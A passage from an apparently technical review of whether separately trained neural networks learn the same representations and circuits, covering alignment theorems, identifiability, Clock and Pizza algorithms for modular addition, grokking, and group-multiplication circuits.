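In this formula, c is a scale, R is an arbitrary rotation, Σₓ describes how the underlying inputs vary, and Σ_ε describes the label noise. S and E come from the singular value decomposition of √Σ_ε V √Σₓ, which breaks that matrix into separate directions with a strength for each. The starting weights, the surrounding matrices and the form in which the network received the data affect at most c and R. The formula is the same for every hidden layer.

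The two-input example also illustrates this. One network receives the inputs x = (x₁, x₂) and the other receives (2x₁, x₂), with the same labels. The smallest penalty gives a hidden layer of about 2.45x in the first network and 3.08x in the second, up to rotation, so the second network has exactly undone the stretching of its first input.

However, the theorem identifies the lowest point of the modified loss but doesn't prove that SGD reaches it, and Ziyin and Chuang leave a proof of convergence as a possibility for later work. Their statement that SGD finds only the aligned solutions therefore goes beyond what they prove, although they report perfect alignment in experiments with deep linear networks.

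Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't support the inference from a simple training rule to similar circuits. The solutions all compute the same function, so simplicity bias plays no part in choosing among them. Gradient flow is at least as simple as SGD, yet it doesn't select a solution. The layers agree partly because, as Ziyin and Chuang show, the intermediate ones only rotate their input, so most of the computation happens in the first and last. A three-layer network and a twenty-layer one can have perfectly matching representations without having the same circuit.

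### Ways the alignment fails

Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break the result. One is gradient flow. Without noise or weight decay, the conserved quantities keep their initial values, so the final network depends on its starting weights.

Weight decay is another. In the first example, decay and noise led to the same solution because the inputs and the noise varied equally in all directions. In the network that receives (2x₁, x₂), slight weight decay without gradient noise gives both layers the same weights, √3 for the first input and √6 for the second. The hidden layer then holds about (3.46x₁, 2.45x₂), so it still gives a larger scale to the input that arrived stretched. When decay and noise are both present, as in much practical training, *Neural Thermodynamics* predicts a compromise between balanced weights and balanced gradients.

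Changing the labels also breaks the alignment, although changing the inputs doesn't. Doubling every value of the first label, noise included, makes the lowest-penalty network give the first input twice as much weight in its hidden layer as the second. Ziyin and Chuang say nobody has yet confirmed this prediction by experiment.

Training can also stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the error could still fall. In the example, a network might learn to return 6x₁ and leave all the weights for x₂ at zero. Those zero weights then make each other's gradients zero, and the representation omits x₂. There is also no reason to expect two networks' representations to agree if each network's training data contains a feature missing from the other's and the labels depend on those features.

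The last condition on the list concerns the learning rate η. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate becomes unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η, and the aligned solution may lie in such a steeply curved region. Training then hovers near that limit, called the edge of stability, and may never reach the aligned solution. Ziyin and Chuang add in a footnote that the proof also fails if the remaining errors depend on the input. This may be the most serious restriction in practice, because real networks usually make larger errors on some kinds of input than on others.

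### From linear to nonlinear networks

Ziyin and colleagues also ran experiments outside the theorem's assumptions. They trained pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits, transforming the images differently for each network, and report perfect alignment between every pair of layers for both linear and tanh networks. But tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so it is a favourable case. They also compared two vision transformers of different sizes, both trained on the ImageNet photographs. The layers were clearly aligned, later ones more than early ones, but either gradient noise or the shared training data could have made them similar. Ziyin and Chuang put the usual CKA score between real models at around 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment.

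Part of the mathematics extends to nonlinear networks. The balance between the gradients of neighbouring layers follows from the symmetry alone, so it applies to any two matrices that affect the output only through their product. In a transformer, these include the query and key matrices in each attention head, which together determine which positions the head reads from. The later steps of the proof, which derive a unique representation from this balance, require the network to be linear.

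ReLU networks have much less symmetry, because one can rescale their units but can't freely mix them. Gradient balance therefore fixes the scale of each unit but not what it detects. Rescaling can't turn one of the two absolute-value networks described earlier into the other, so balance alone would not lead separate runs to the same one. Gradient noise might still make one of them more likely, but showing that would require a different argument.

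Ziyin and colleagues point out that plain SGD leaves the choice of rotation open, whereas Adam's separate step sizes would generally break that symmetry too. It is also unclear how strong the penalty on gradients is in practice. Simon and colleagues describe it as apparently weaker than another effect of finite steps, which steers training away from sharply curved regions of the loss.

There is better evidence that noise selects solutions of some kind in ordinary networks. In the recorded talk *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, Ganguli (2023) considers two neurons with identical incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases. Every training example gives both the same gradient, so SGD can never separate them. If two neurons are only similar, the noise that would push them apart fades as they become more alike. Under some conditions, this draws them together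 even when the average gradient drives them apart. His group found many blocks of near-duplicate neurons in two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In VGG-16, they appeared only in the layers after the width increases from 256 channels to 512. Noise had in effect made these networks smaller, but Ganguli doesn't compare separate runs, which could each have collapsed to a different small network.

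### Large and small starting weights

In the linear example, if u and v both start near zero, u² − v² does too, and gradient flow brings both u and v close to √6. Runs that start with very small weights therefore reach nearly the same solution, even without noise or weight decay. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) develops this idea into a theory meant for large nonlinear networks of any architecture.

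They follow just two inputs whose representations are close together. Over such a short distance they treat all the layers before the hidden layer as one linear map and all the layers after it as another, and they apply gradient descent to the two maps directly. The architecture enters only through two effective learning rates, one for each map, which they fit to the observed training. If these rates are equal, the final distance d between the two representations is given by

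$$d^2 = \frac{D}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{D^2}{4} + (\Delta x\,\Delta y)^2}$$

where Δx is the distance between the inputs, Δy is the distance between their targets, and D depends on the starting weights. In the earlier example, take two inputs that differ by 1 in x₁, so that Δx = 1 and Δy = 6. D is then the starting value of u² − v². With D = 5 the formula gives d = 3, as in run A; with D = −5 it gives d = 2, as in run B; and with D = 0 it gives √6.

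When the starting weights are large, D dominates, and the final representation reflects the random start and the distances between inputs. When the starting weights are small, D almost vanishes, and the distances between inputs and between targets determine the representation. Simon and colleagues describe a similar division between "lazy" training, in which the hidden layers barely change, and "rich" training, in which they adapt to the task. In their example, a network of 200 ReLU units learns to imitate one with three. When they scaled down the larger network's output, its units grew and clustered around the directions that the three units used. When they scaled up the output, the error still fell, but the units hardly moved.

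Van Rossem and Saxe tested their theory on XOR. Inputs with the same target have Δy = 0, so their representations should merge when the starting weights are small. In a 20-layer network, they merged with small starting weights but not with large ones. In a two-layer network, only one of the two pairs merged. The theory assumes a network flexible enough to move its representations freely, and two layers apparently weren't enough for that.

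In another task, the images showed a blurred spot, and a separate signal determined whether the network had to report its horizontal or its vertical position. A five-layer tanh network discarded the position it didn't have to report when its starting weights were small, but kept both when they were large.

The theory fits real data less closely. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits 50 times and, for each pair of images in a set of 100, averaged the distance between their representations over the runs. These averages correlated at 0.70 with the predicted distances, after an adjustment for geometric contradictions between predictions made pair by pair. Leaving out pairs of the same digit lowered the correlation to 0.51. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory from two points to large datasets.

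If the theory is roughly right, though, the same training rule can produce similar or different runs depending on the size of the starting weights. At sizes where the runs are similar, they are similar because they share data.

### When equal outputs fix the representation

Identifiability theory sets aside how training works and asks how much a network's outputs reveal about its representation. Language models and many image classifiers compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

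$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

where f(x) is the final representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for each possible label. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that the outputs of such a model determine its representation up to a linear transformation.

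For a reference label y₀, the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If two models give the same probabilities for every input and label, these products are the same in both. With enough labels whose vectors point in independent directions, solving the resulting equations gives one model's f(x) as a fixed matrix times the other's. This requires diversity, meaning that neither the representations nor the label vectors are confined to a smaller subspace. The condition is easy to meet in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

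This argument doesn't depend on the optimizer, so any training method that produced the same probabilities would produce final representations that are equivalent up to a linear transformation. That is a loose standard, because the hidden layers of runs A and B also meet it, even though one emphasizes x₁ and the other x₂. The perfect Platonic theorem is stricter than identifiability because it doesn't allow such stretching.

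Separate training runs never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat, and another gives it one in a billion. This adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence, but it changes the logarithm of the probability, which determines the representation, by almost 7.

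Nielsen and colleagues base a construction on this. They start with a model that groups its inputs into one cluster per label, and build a second model by shuffling the clusters and their label vectors together. Lengthening all the label vectors raises the probability of the same answers in both models, so the unlikely labels, whose probabilities differ between the models, contribute less to the divergence. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. Over the same range, a similarity score that would be 1 for linearly equivalent representations stayed at or below 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations.

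Nielsen and colleagues also found shuffled clusters in trained networks. In one image classifier, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships. In a retrained copy, it lay between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity score of only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the two models' probabilities were not nearly equal (the divergence between them was about 1.1). They had also limited the representation to two dimensions, which leaves few ways to arrange ten clusters without overlap. Still, the example shows that equal performance is poor evidence of a shared representation.

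Larger networks may learn more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths from 16 to 256 units on an artificial task in two dimensions, and found that representations were more similar among the wider networks. Roeder and colleagues likewise found that representations came closer to linear equivalence as models and datasets grew. Neither result proves that representations become fully equivalent in large models. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models must have similar representations if they are close by a stricter measure, which takes unlikely labels into account, but their image classifiers were too far apart for this guarantee to apply.

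These identifiability results all concern the final representation and the label vectors. Most of a network's circuits are in earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues call extending the results to those layers an open problem.

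## Modular addition: one task and several apparent algorithms

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

Researchers use this task because the trained networks are small enough to examine in full. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run a network on all of them and record every activation. Each input also has one right answer, so any two fully accurate networks compute the same function and can differ only in how they compute it.

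Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these inputs and worked out how it computed the rest. The network first turns each number into an embedding, a learned list of 128 values. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, to the embeddings. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were significant in the trained embeddings, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

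A frequency k places the numbers around a circle, each k/p of a full turn beyond the one before. The number t has the coordinates

$$(\cos w_k t,\ \sin w_k t), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, and the network has one such circle for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

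### Two ways to add on a circle

On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. One method is to add the angles. The total is 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, and 60° is the position of 2. But the network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

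The coordinates of 9 are (0, −1) and those of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°. Every term is the product of a coordinate of one input and a coordinate of the other. An attention head can compute such products because it multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, which avoids multiplying the inputs by taking the midpoint between the two points. For 9 and 5 the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.5 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is again 60°, so the answer is 2.

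The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30°, directly opposite the one for 9 + 5, and doubling either angle gives 60°. The midpoints for each answer lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, as in the small network A described earlier. If the midpoint is (x, y), a simple version uses

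$$\big(|x|-|y|,\ \ (|x+y|-|x-y|)/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

For 9 + 5 this gives (0.18, 0.35), at an angle of about 63°. The nearest number on the dial is still 2. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this step in trained networks.

The network then gives each candidate answer c a score. For a single frequency, the two methods give

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

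Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so the right answer to 9 + 5 scores 1 with the Clock and 0.5 with the Pizza.

This factor causes trouble when the inputs lie opposite each other. The pairs 9 and 3 and 8 and 2 both have their midpoint at the centre of the dial, which has no angle, so the midpoint can't show that the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 10. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and frequency 1, the factor for 0 and 29 is only 0.027. At frequency 2, they almost coincide and the factor is 0.999, so a second circle can supply the answer.

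Zhong and colleagues also found "accompanying" circles suited to this problem. On the dial, such a circle turns 60° per hour and needs no doubling. The hours 9 and 3 both land at 180°, and the point opposite their midpoint is at 0°, the position of 12. For 8 and 2, the same steps lead to 300°, the position of 10. In the Pizza network the team examined, however, these extra circles had little influence on the final answers.

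The Clock needs several frequencies too, for a different reason. With p = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies separates it from the right answer. One frequency can be enough in principle, though the gaps between scores would be very small. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network whose weights follow such waves with random offsets will almost certainly give the right answer if it is wide enough, whichever frequencies it uses.

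### Which networks used which method

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention weights they held constant. With constant weights, the attention layer can only add the two embeddings, so it cannot multiply one input by the other. Using two tests, they classified the standard network as a Clock and the constant-attention network as a Pizza.

The first test compares the effects on a score of moving each embedding slightly. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so moving either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one embedding depends on the value of the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard one.

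The second test measures how much the score of the right answer varies among inputs with the same difference a − b, compared with its variation over all inputs. A result near 0 means the difference explains nearly all the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts for a single frequency. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard network. With only one circle kept at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

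They then varied the mix of constant and learned attention. Networks usually learned the Pizza when attention was mostly constant and the Clock when it was mostly learned. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to switch to the Clock. The proposed explanation is that extra width gives the linear layers more capacity, while an attention head still gives each position a single weight. The architecture thus strongly affected which algorithm the networks learned, even though the task and the kind of training stayed the same.

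"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that different starting weights could also change the method a network learns. But its main experiments drew a new attention setting for every run, so they provide little evidence of how often the seed alone changes the method.

Some networks used several methods or several copies of one method. The Pizza network gave the correct answer for 32.8% of inputs with one circle, 91.4% with three (a footnote gives 99.7%) and 100% with all six, including the accompanying circles. In networks near the boundary between the methods, some circles could behave like a Clock and others like a Pizza.

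Most of the networks fell outside the main comparison. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that Zhong and colleagues counted as circular. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, so the Clock and the Pizza don't cover everything that training produced. But the cut-off was strict, and a network could miss it because its main directions blended two circles, so these figures may exaggerate the variety.

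### The approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us solve a problem modulo n by splitting n into factors that share no divisor other than 1. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders on division by 7 and 13 together determine any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in both the list 3, 10, 17, … and the list 10, 23, 36, …, and only 10 is in both. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

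A neuron can detect a coset. If n = 66 and the neuron responds as a wave of frequency 11, each increase of 1 in the input advances the wave by 60°, so the neuron responds equally to all multiples of 6, which form a coset. If n is the prime number 67, each increase advances the wave by 59.1°, and the responses to 0, 6, 12 and 18 are similar but not equal (1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961). McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as the numbers reached by taking equal steps in either direction from a central number, in this case steps of 6.

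The proposed algorithm uses a few random frequencies, each with neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. The network adds their contributions, and the right answer gets the highest total because it fits every frequency. One frequency alone rules out little, since its wave is positive for about half of all numbers (33 of 67 in the example).

They prove that a modest number of frequencies is enough. If m is the number of frequencies and

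$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score. For an even chance of a 10% lead, four frequencies are enough when n = 59 and eight when n = 5,900. A network that used every frequency would need 29 and 2,950. The theorem assumes that the neurons respond as waves and that the frequencies are random, so it doesn't explain why training produces either.

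McCracken and colleagues tested the assumption about waves on networks with one to four layers, using many training settings and both prime and composite n. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons of every layer with such waves left simple feedforward networks fully accurate over a wide range of settings. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b, so the neurons of the two architectures match only partly.

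For whole networks, McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of n, as the theorem suggests. The exception was single-layer networks without trainable embeddings, which learned all n/2 frequencies. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduced the number to a handful, but the researchers don't know why.

Almost any neuron that responds as a wave meets the definition of an approximate coset, so the waves aren't strong evidence for a Chinese Remainder algorithm. The networks trained with n = 66 are better evidence, because they tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't correspond to any exact coset, and in those cases they weren't applying the ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem.

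### A dispute about facts or about the level of description

Much of this dispute is about how finely to describe an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a standard graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that quite different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute the features. Their result supports weak universality at a coarse level of description, but it does not show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong at the finer level.

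Researchers also disagree about whether trained networks use the Clock at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. They grouped the neurons after the attention layer by frequency and examined their inputs for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. If the attention layer had already added the angles, as in the Clock, these inputs would trace a circle. In both networks they filled a disc instead, as the midpoints in the Pizza do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report the same geometry across hundreds of circuits and conclude that the Clock doesn't occur in practice.

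They did find a real difference in a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. The inputs to its neurons formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, which needs four dimensions. Training again produced waves and circles, but the representation depended on how the architecture combined the inputs.

The disc doesn't explain why the two kinds of network gave such different results on the earlier tests. Those tests measured the final scores and how they respond to small changes in the embeddings, whereas the disc describes what enters the hidden neurons. Both sets of measurements can be correct if the two kinds of network treat the disc differently in later steps. In that case, "Clock" would describe a pattern in the outputs rather than how the attention layer works.

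The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed already had elements of both methods. Only two of its four attention heads computed products of the inputs, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The input-dependent weights of the other two heads cancelled, so together they passed on the sum of the embeddings, which is the first step of the Pizza method. For frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the products presumably came from the ReLU layer after the attention heads.

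Evidence for the Pizza also comes from simpler networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention, using p = 23. When they replaced ReLU after training, accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square but fell to 3.6% with the cube. So the network relied on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which the Pizza uses to double angles.

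In their simplified model of this network, each neuron's contribution contains the square of the Pizza factor. Summing many neurons with evenly spread offsets cancels most of the errors but leaves two false peaks, at 2a and 2b. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the network therefore also boosts 18 and 10, each half as much as the right answer, 14.

The description of the Pizza algorithm does not explain how the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step by listing the layer's outputs for every input, and sets out to explain how the neurons produce those outputs. Two networks could match in every step of the Pizza algorithm and still double the angle in different ways.

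The circles are the most widely replicated finding. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing seven. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in a network that receives the numbers as images and generates an image of the answer. This network also used trigonometric identities to combine the features. It differs greatly from a one-layer transformer, so the circles are more likely to come from the structure of the task than from any particular architecture.

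### How a run arrives at its frequencies

The specific frequencies vary much more between runs. Nanda and colleagues trained the same transformer with five seeds. The main run used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and another used 40, 44 and 53. No two runs shared more than one frequency.

No set of frequencies is preferred because the task has a symmetry. If p is prime, multiplying every number by k modulo p turns a circle of frequency 1 into a circle of frequency k. The multiplication also keeps every sum correct, because k(a + b) = ka + kb. No frequency therefore has an advantage on the full table of sums, and the choice must come from the random starting weights or the random selection of training examples. Two networks with different frequencies can have the same circuit once a researcher relabels the numbers, but a direct comparison of their neurons would miss this.

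Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how training selects frequencies. The random initial embeddings contain every frequency at a similar strength. With p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, and typically three to five grew into clear circles during training while the rest faded almost to nothing. Larger embeddings kept more frequencies.

A frequency that started out stronger was more likely to survive. The researchers fixed ten sets of starting embeddings and trained each 50 times, varying the other starting weights and the training examples. The correlation between initial strength and survival rate was 0.85. When they directly made one frequency much stronger than the others, it survived nearly every time, and when they made one much weaker, it rarely did.

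Ding and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict survival from a frequency's initial strength and early growth, and it was right 83.8% of the time. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that all of them will fade is right 86% of the time, so the classifier adds nothing unless they balanced the number of surviving and fading frequencies. The interventions are better evidence that the starting point matters.

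A network needs several frequencies to answer reliably, so the surviving ones don't simply compete. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network failed at the task. With two, its error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. In another test, they started two frequencies strong and all the others near zero. The strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the suppressed frequencies instead of keeping the second strongest.

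He and colleagues analyse how frequencies compete inside a single neuron. Under gradient flow from small random weights, each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current size and on how well its waves in the input and output weights line up. The frequency that starts largest and best aligned grows faster and faster until it dominates the neuron. This may explain some of the randomness in the other study, where the starting embeddings were fixed but the other weights were not.

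Two networks can learn the same set of frequencies even if different frequencies win in individual neurons. The networks in He and colleagues' study had 512 neurons for only 11 possible frequencies, so every frequency won in some neurons, and the seed mainly determined which ones. When a network keeps only four out of 29 frequencies, there are 23,751 possible sets, and two runs will rarely end with the same one. The same kind of competition can therefore produce closely matching runs or clearly different ones, depending on how many frequencies the architecture keeps.

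### Grokking and path dependence

Nanda and colleagues' transformers also showed grokking, the late jump in accuracy on new examples. The researchers tracked the Fourier circuit during training by measuring the network's error using only the five frequencies it ended up using.

In the main run, the network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between then and pass 9,400, the Fourier circuit grew while accuracy on new examples stayed low. Accuracy jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. A general circuit can therefore grow gradually even when grokking is sudden, which critics of the gradual account doubted. This run doesn't show that the circuit formed by merging narrower ones.

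The runs from all five seeds finished memorising at about the same time but reached the later phases at different times. Every run replaced its memorised solution with one based on circles, so path dependence was low for the general method. However, the frequencies depended on chance differences at the start. He and colleagues found that components of many frequencies grow together while a network memorises, and that weight decay later prunes the weaker ones in each neuron. A frequency can therefore keep an early advantage after the memorised solution is gone.

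Nanda and colleagues used all the training examples at every step instead of random batches, so the circles and the differences between runs both appeared with a non-stochastic version of the training rule. However, grokking required some form of regularization (a pressure against overfitting, such as weight decay).

Networks can also learn the task without a long delay. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare grokking with steady learning while keeping the architecture, data and regularization the same.

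Their subtitle is "Same features, different encodings". In both groups, each neuron mostly used the sine and cosine of a single frequency. A neuron that fits this pattern perfectly scores 0.5, and the averages were 0.43 with grokking and 0.53 with steady learning. Both routes therefore led to the same kind of feature, but the comparison didn't test whether two networks used the same frequencies. In a second task, classifying simulated magnetic materials as ordered or disordered, both routes led to neurons that tracked the material's energy.

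The difference in encoding is in how many small weights a network can lose before it starts to fail. For modular addition, steadily trained networks that began with smaller weights tolerated more pruning, but they also had higher training error. The most extreme one lost 95% of its weights with only a 5% drop in accuracy. But it was trained with ten times the usual weight decay, and Manning-Coe and colleagues report that the Fourier pattern was breaking down at that point, so it is a poor example of the same features in a more compact form.

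Raising the batch size from 64 to 200 eliminated the usual advantage of steady learning, and that advantage never appeared in the task with magnetic materials. A small change in how the training rule was applied was enough to alter how compactly the networks stored their features.

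## Group multiplication and recurrent networks trained many times

Modular addition is a group operation, and other groups provide related tasks for comparing networks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to give an element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. When three elements are combined in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, swapping the order of the two can change the result.

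### Rearrangements as matrices

In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. This section uses the term "matrix representation" because "representation" can also mean a network's pattern of activations.

For three objects, the matrices can describe movements of an equilateral triangle. Number its corners 1, 2 and 3, with 3 at the top and 1 at the bottom left. An anticlockwise turn of 120° moves corner 3 to the place of 1, 1 to the place of 2, and 2 to the place of 3. Flipping the triangle from left to right swaps whatever is at the bottom two places. A turn followed by a flip gives

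$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

where the turn is the matrix on the right because it comes first. The result leaves corner 1 in place and swaps the other two.

The same group has a simpler matrix representation, called the sign, in which each matrix is a single number. The sign is 1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. When two rearrangements are combined, the sign of the result is the product of their signs, but the sign alone isn't enough to distinguish all six rearrangements.

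Larger groups have more representations that a network could use. The group of 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects has six useful matrix representations that don't split into smaller ones: the sign, two with four dimensions (called "standard" and "standard-sign"), two with five, and one with six.

### An algorithm for any group

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained to combine group elements use these matrices in three steps. The network first looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs. It then multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the product ab. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c with

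$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, its inverse undoes ab and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

For the triangle, the right answer scores 2, the trace of the identity. Two wrong answers score −1, the trace of each turn, and the other three score 0, the trace of each flip. If the network adds the scores from the sign, the right answer gets 3 and the best wrong answer gets 0, so the lead grows from 2 to 3. A network can therefore increase its lead by using several matrix representations together. In modular addition, each frequency is a separate matrix representation whose matrices are rotations.

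Chughtai and colleagues first tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, trained on permutations of five objects. The network learned the sign and standard representations. Seven hidden units were used only for the sign representation, 119 only for the standard, and two were always off. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden activations that corresponded to the standard matrix of ab, the average error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

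### What varied between seeds

They then trained this kind of network and a one-layer transformer on seven groups, with four seeds each. Two of the groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, and two were the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. The other three were all permutations of five objects, all permutations of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. The results for all permutations of five objects follow, with the matrix representations listed in the order each network learned them.

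| Seed | One hidden layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5a | sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5b | sign, standard |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |

Here 5a and 5b are the two five-dimensional representations. The number of representations learned also depended on the architecture. For addition modulo 113, the networks with one hidden layer used between 10 and 15 frequencies, while the transformers used three or four despite having more parameters. For permutations of six objects, the four networks with one hidden layer each learned a different set of matrix representations. Three of the four transformers learned the same two representations in the same order, and the fourth learned only one of them.

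Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the family of solutions is fixed but that which one a network learns is somewhat arbitrary. This supports weak universality, because every run appeared to use the same three steps. It counts against strong universality, because a researcher who had fully analysed the second network in the left-hand column would not have known to look for the other circuits in the first.

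The permutation results are stronger evidence against strong universality than the different frequencies found in modular addition. Different frequencies can belong to the same circuit under different labels, but for permutations of five objects, no relabelling that preserves the multiplication table turns one of the six matrix representations into another.

The choice was only partly random, however. In 50 further runs of the network with one hidden layer, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Standard-sign, 5a and 5b appeared less often and about equally, and the six-dimensional representation never appeared. Lower-dimensional representations were generally more common, but dimension can't explain why standard appeared more often than standard-sign. The two have the same number of dimensions, and according to Chughtai and colleagues, standard-sign performs better for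 the same total size of weights.

The order of learning showed a similar trend. With five objects, networks learned the sign first in all eight runs in the table. Some networks with a small hidden layer lost it late in training and used the freed capacity for a larger matrix representation. This loss of an early circuit is evidence against strong path dependence in those networks.

Chughtai and colleagues could compare runs in this detail because they knew every possible matrix representation in advance and kept the task and architecture the same. They used the AdamW optimizer with weight decay and all the training examples at every step, so there was no noise from random batches.

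### The same networks read as coset detectors

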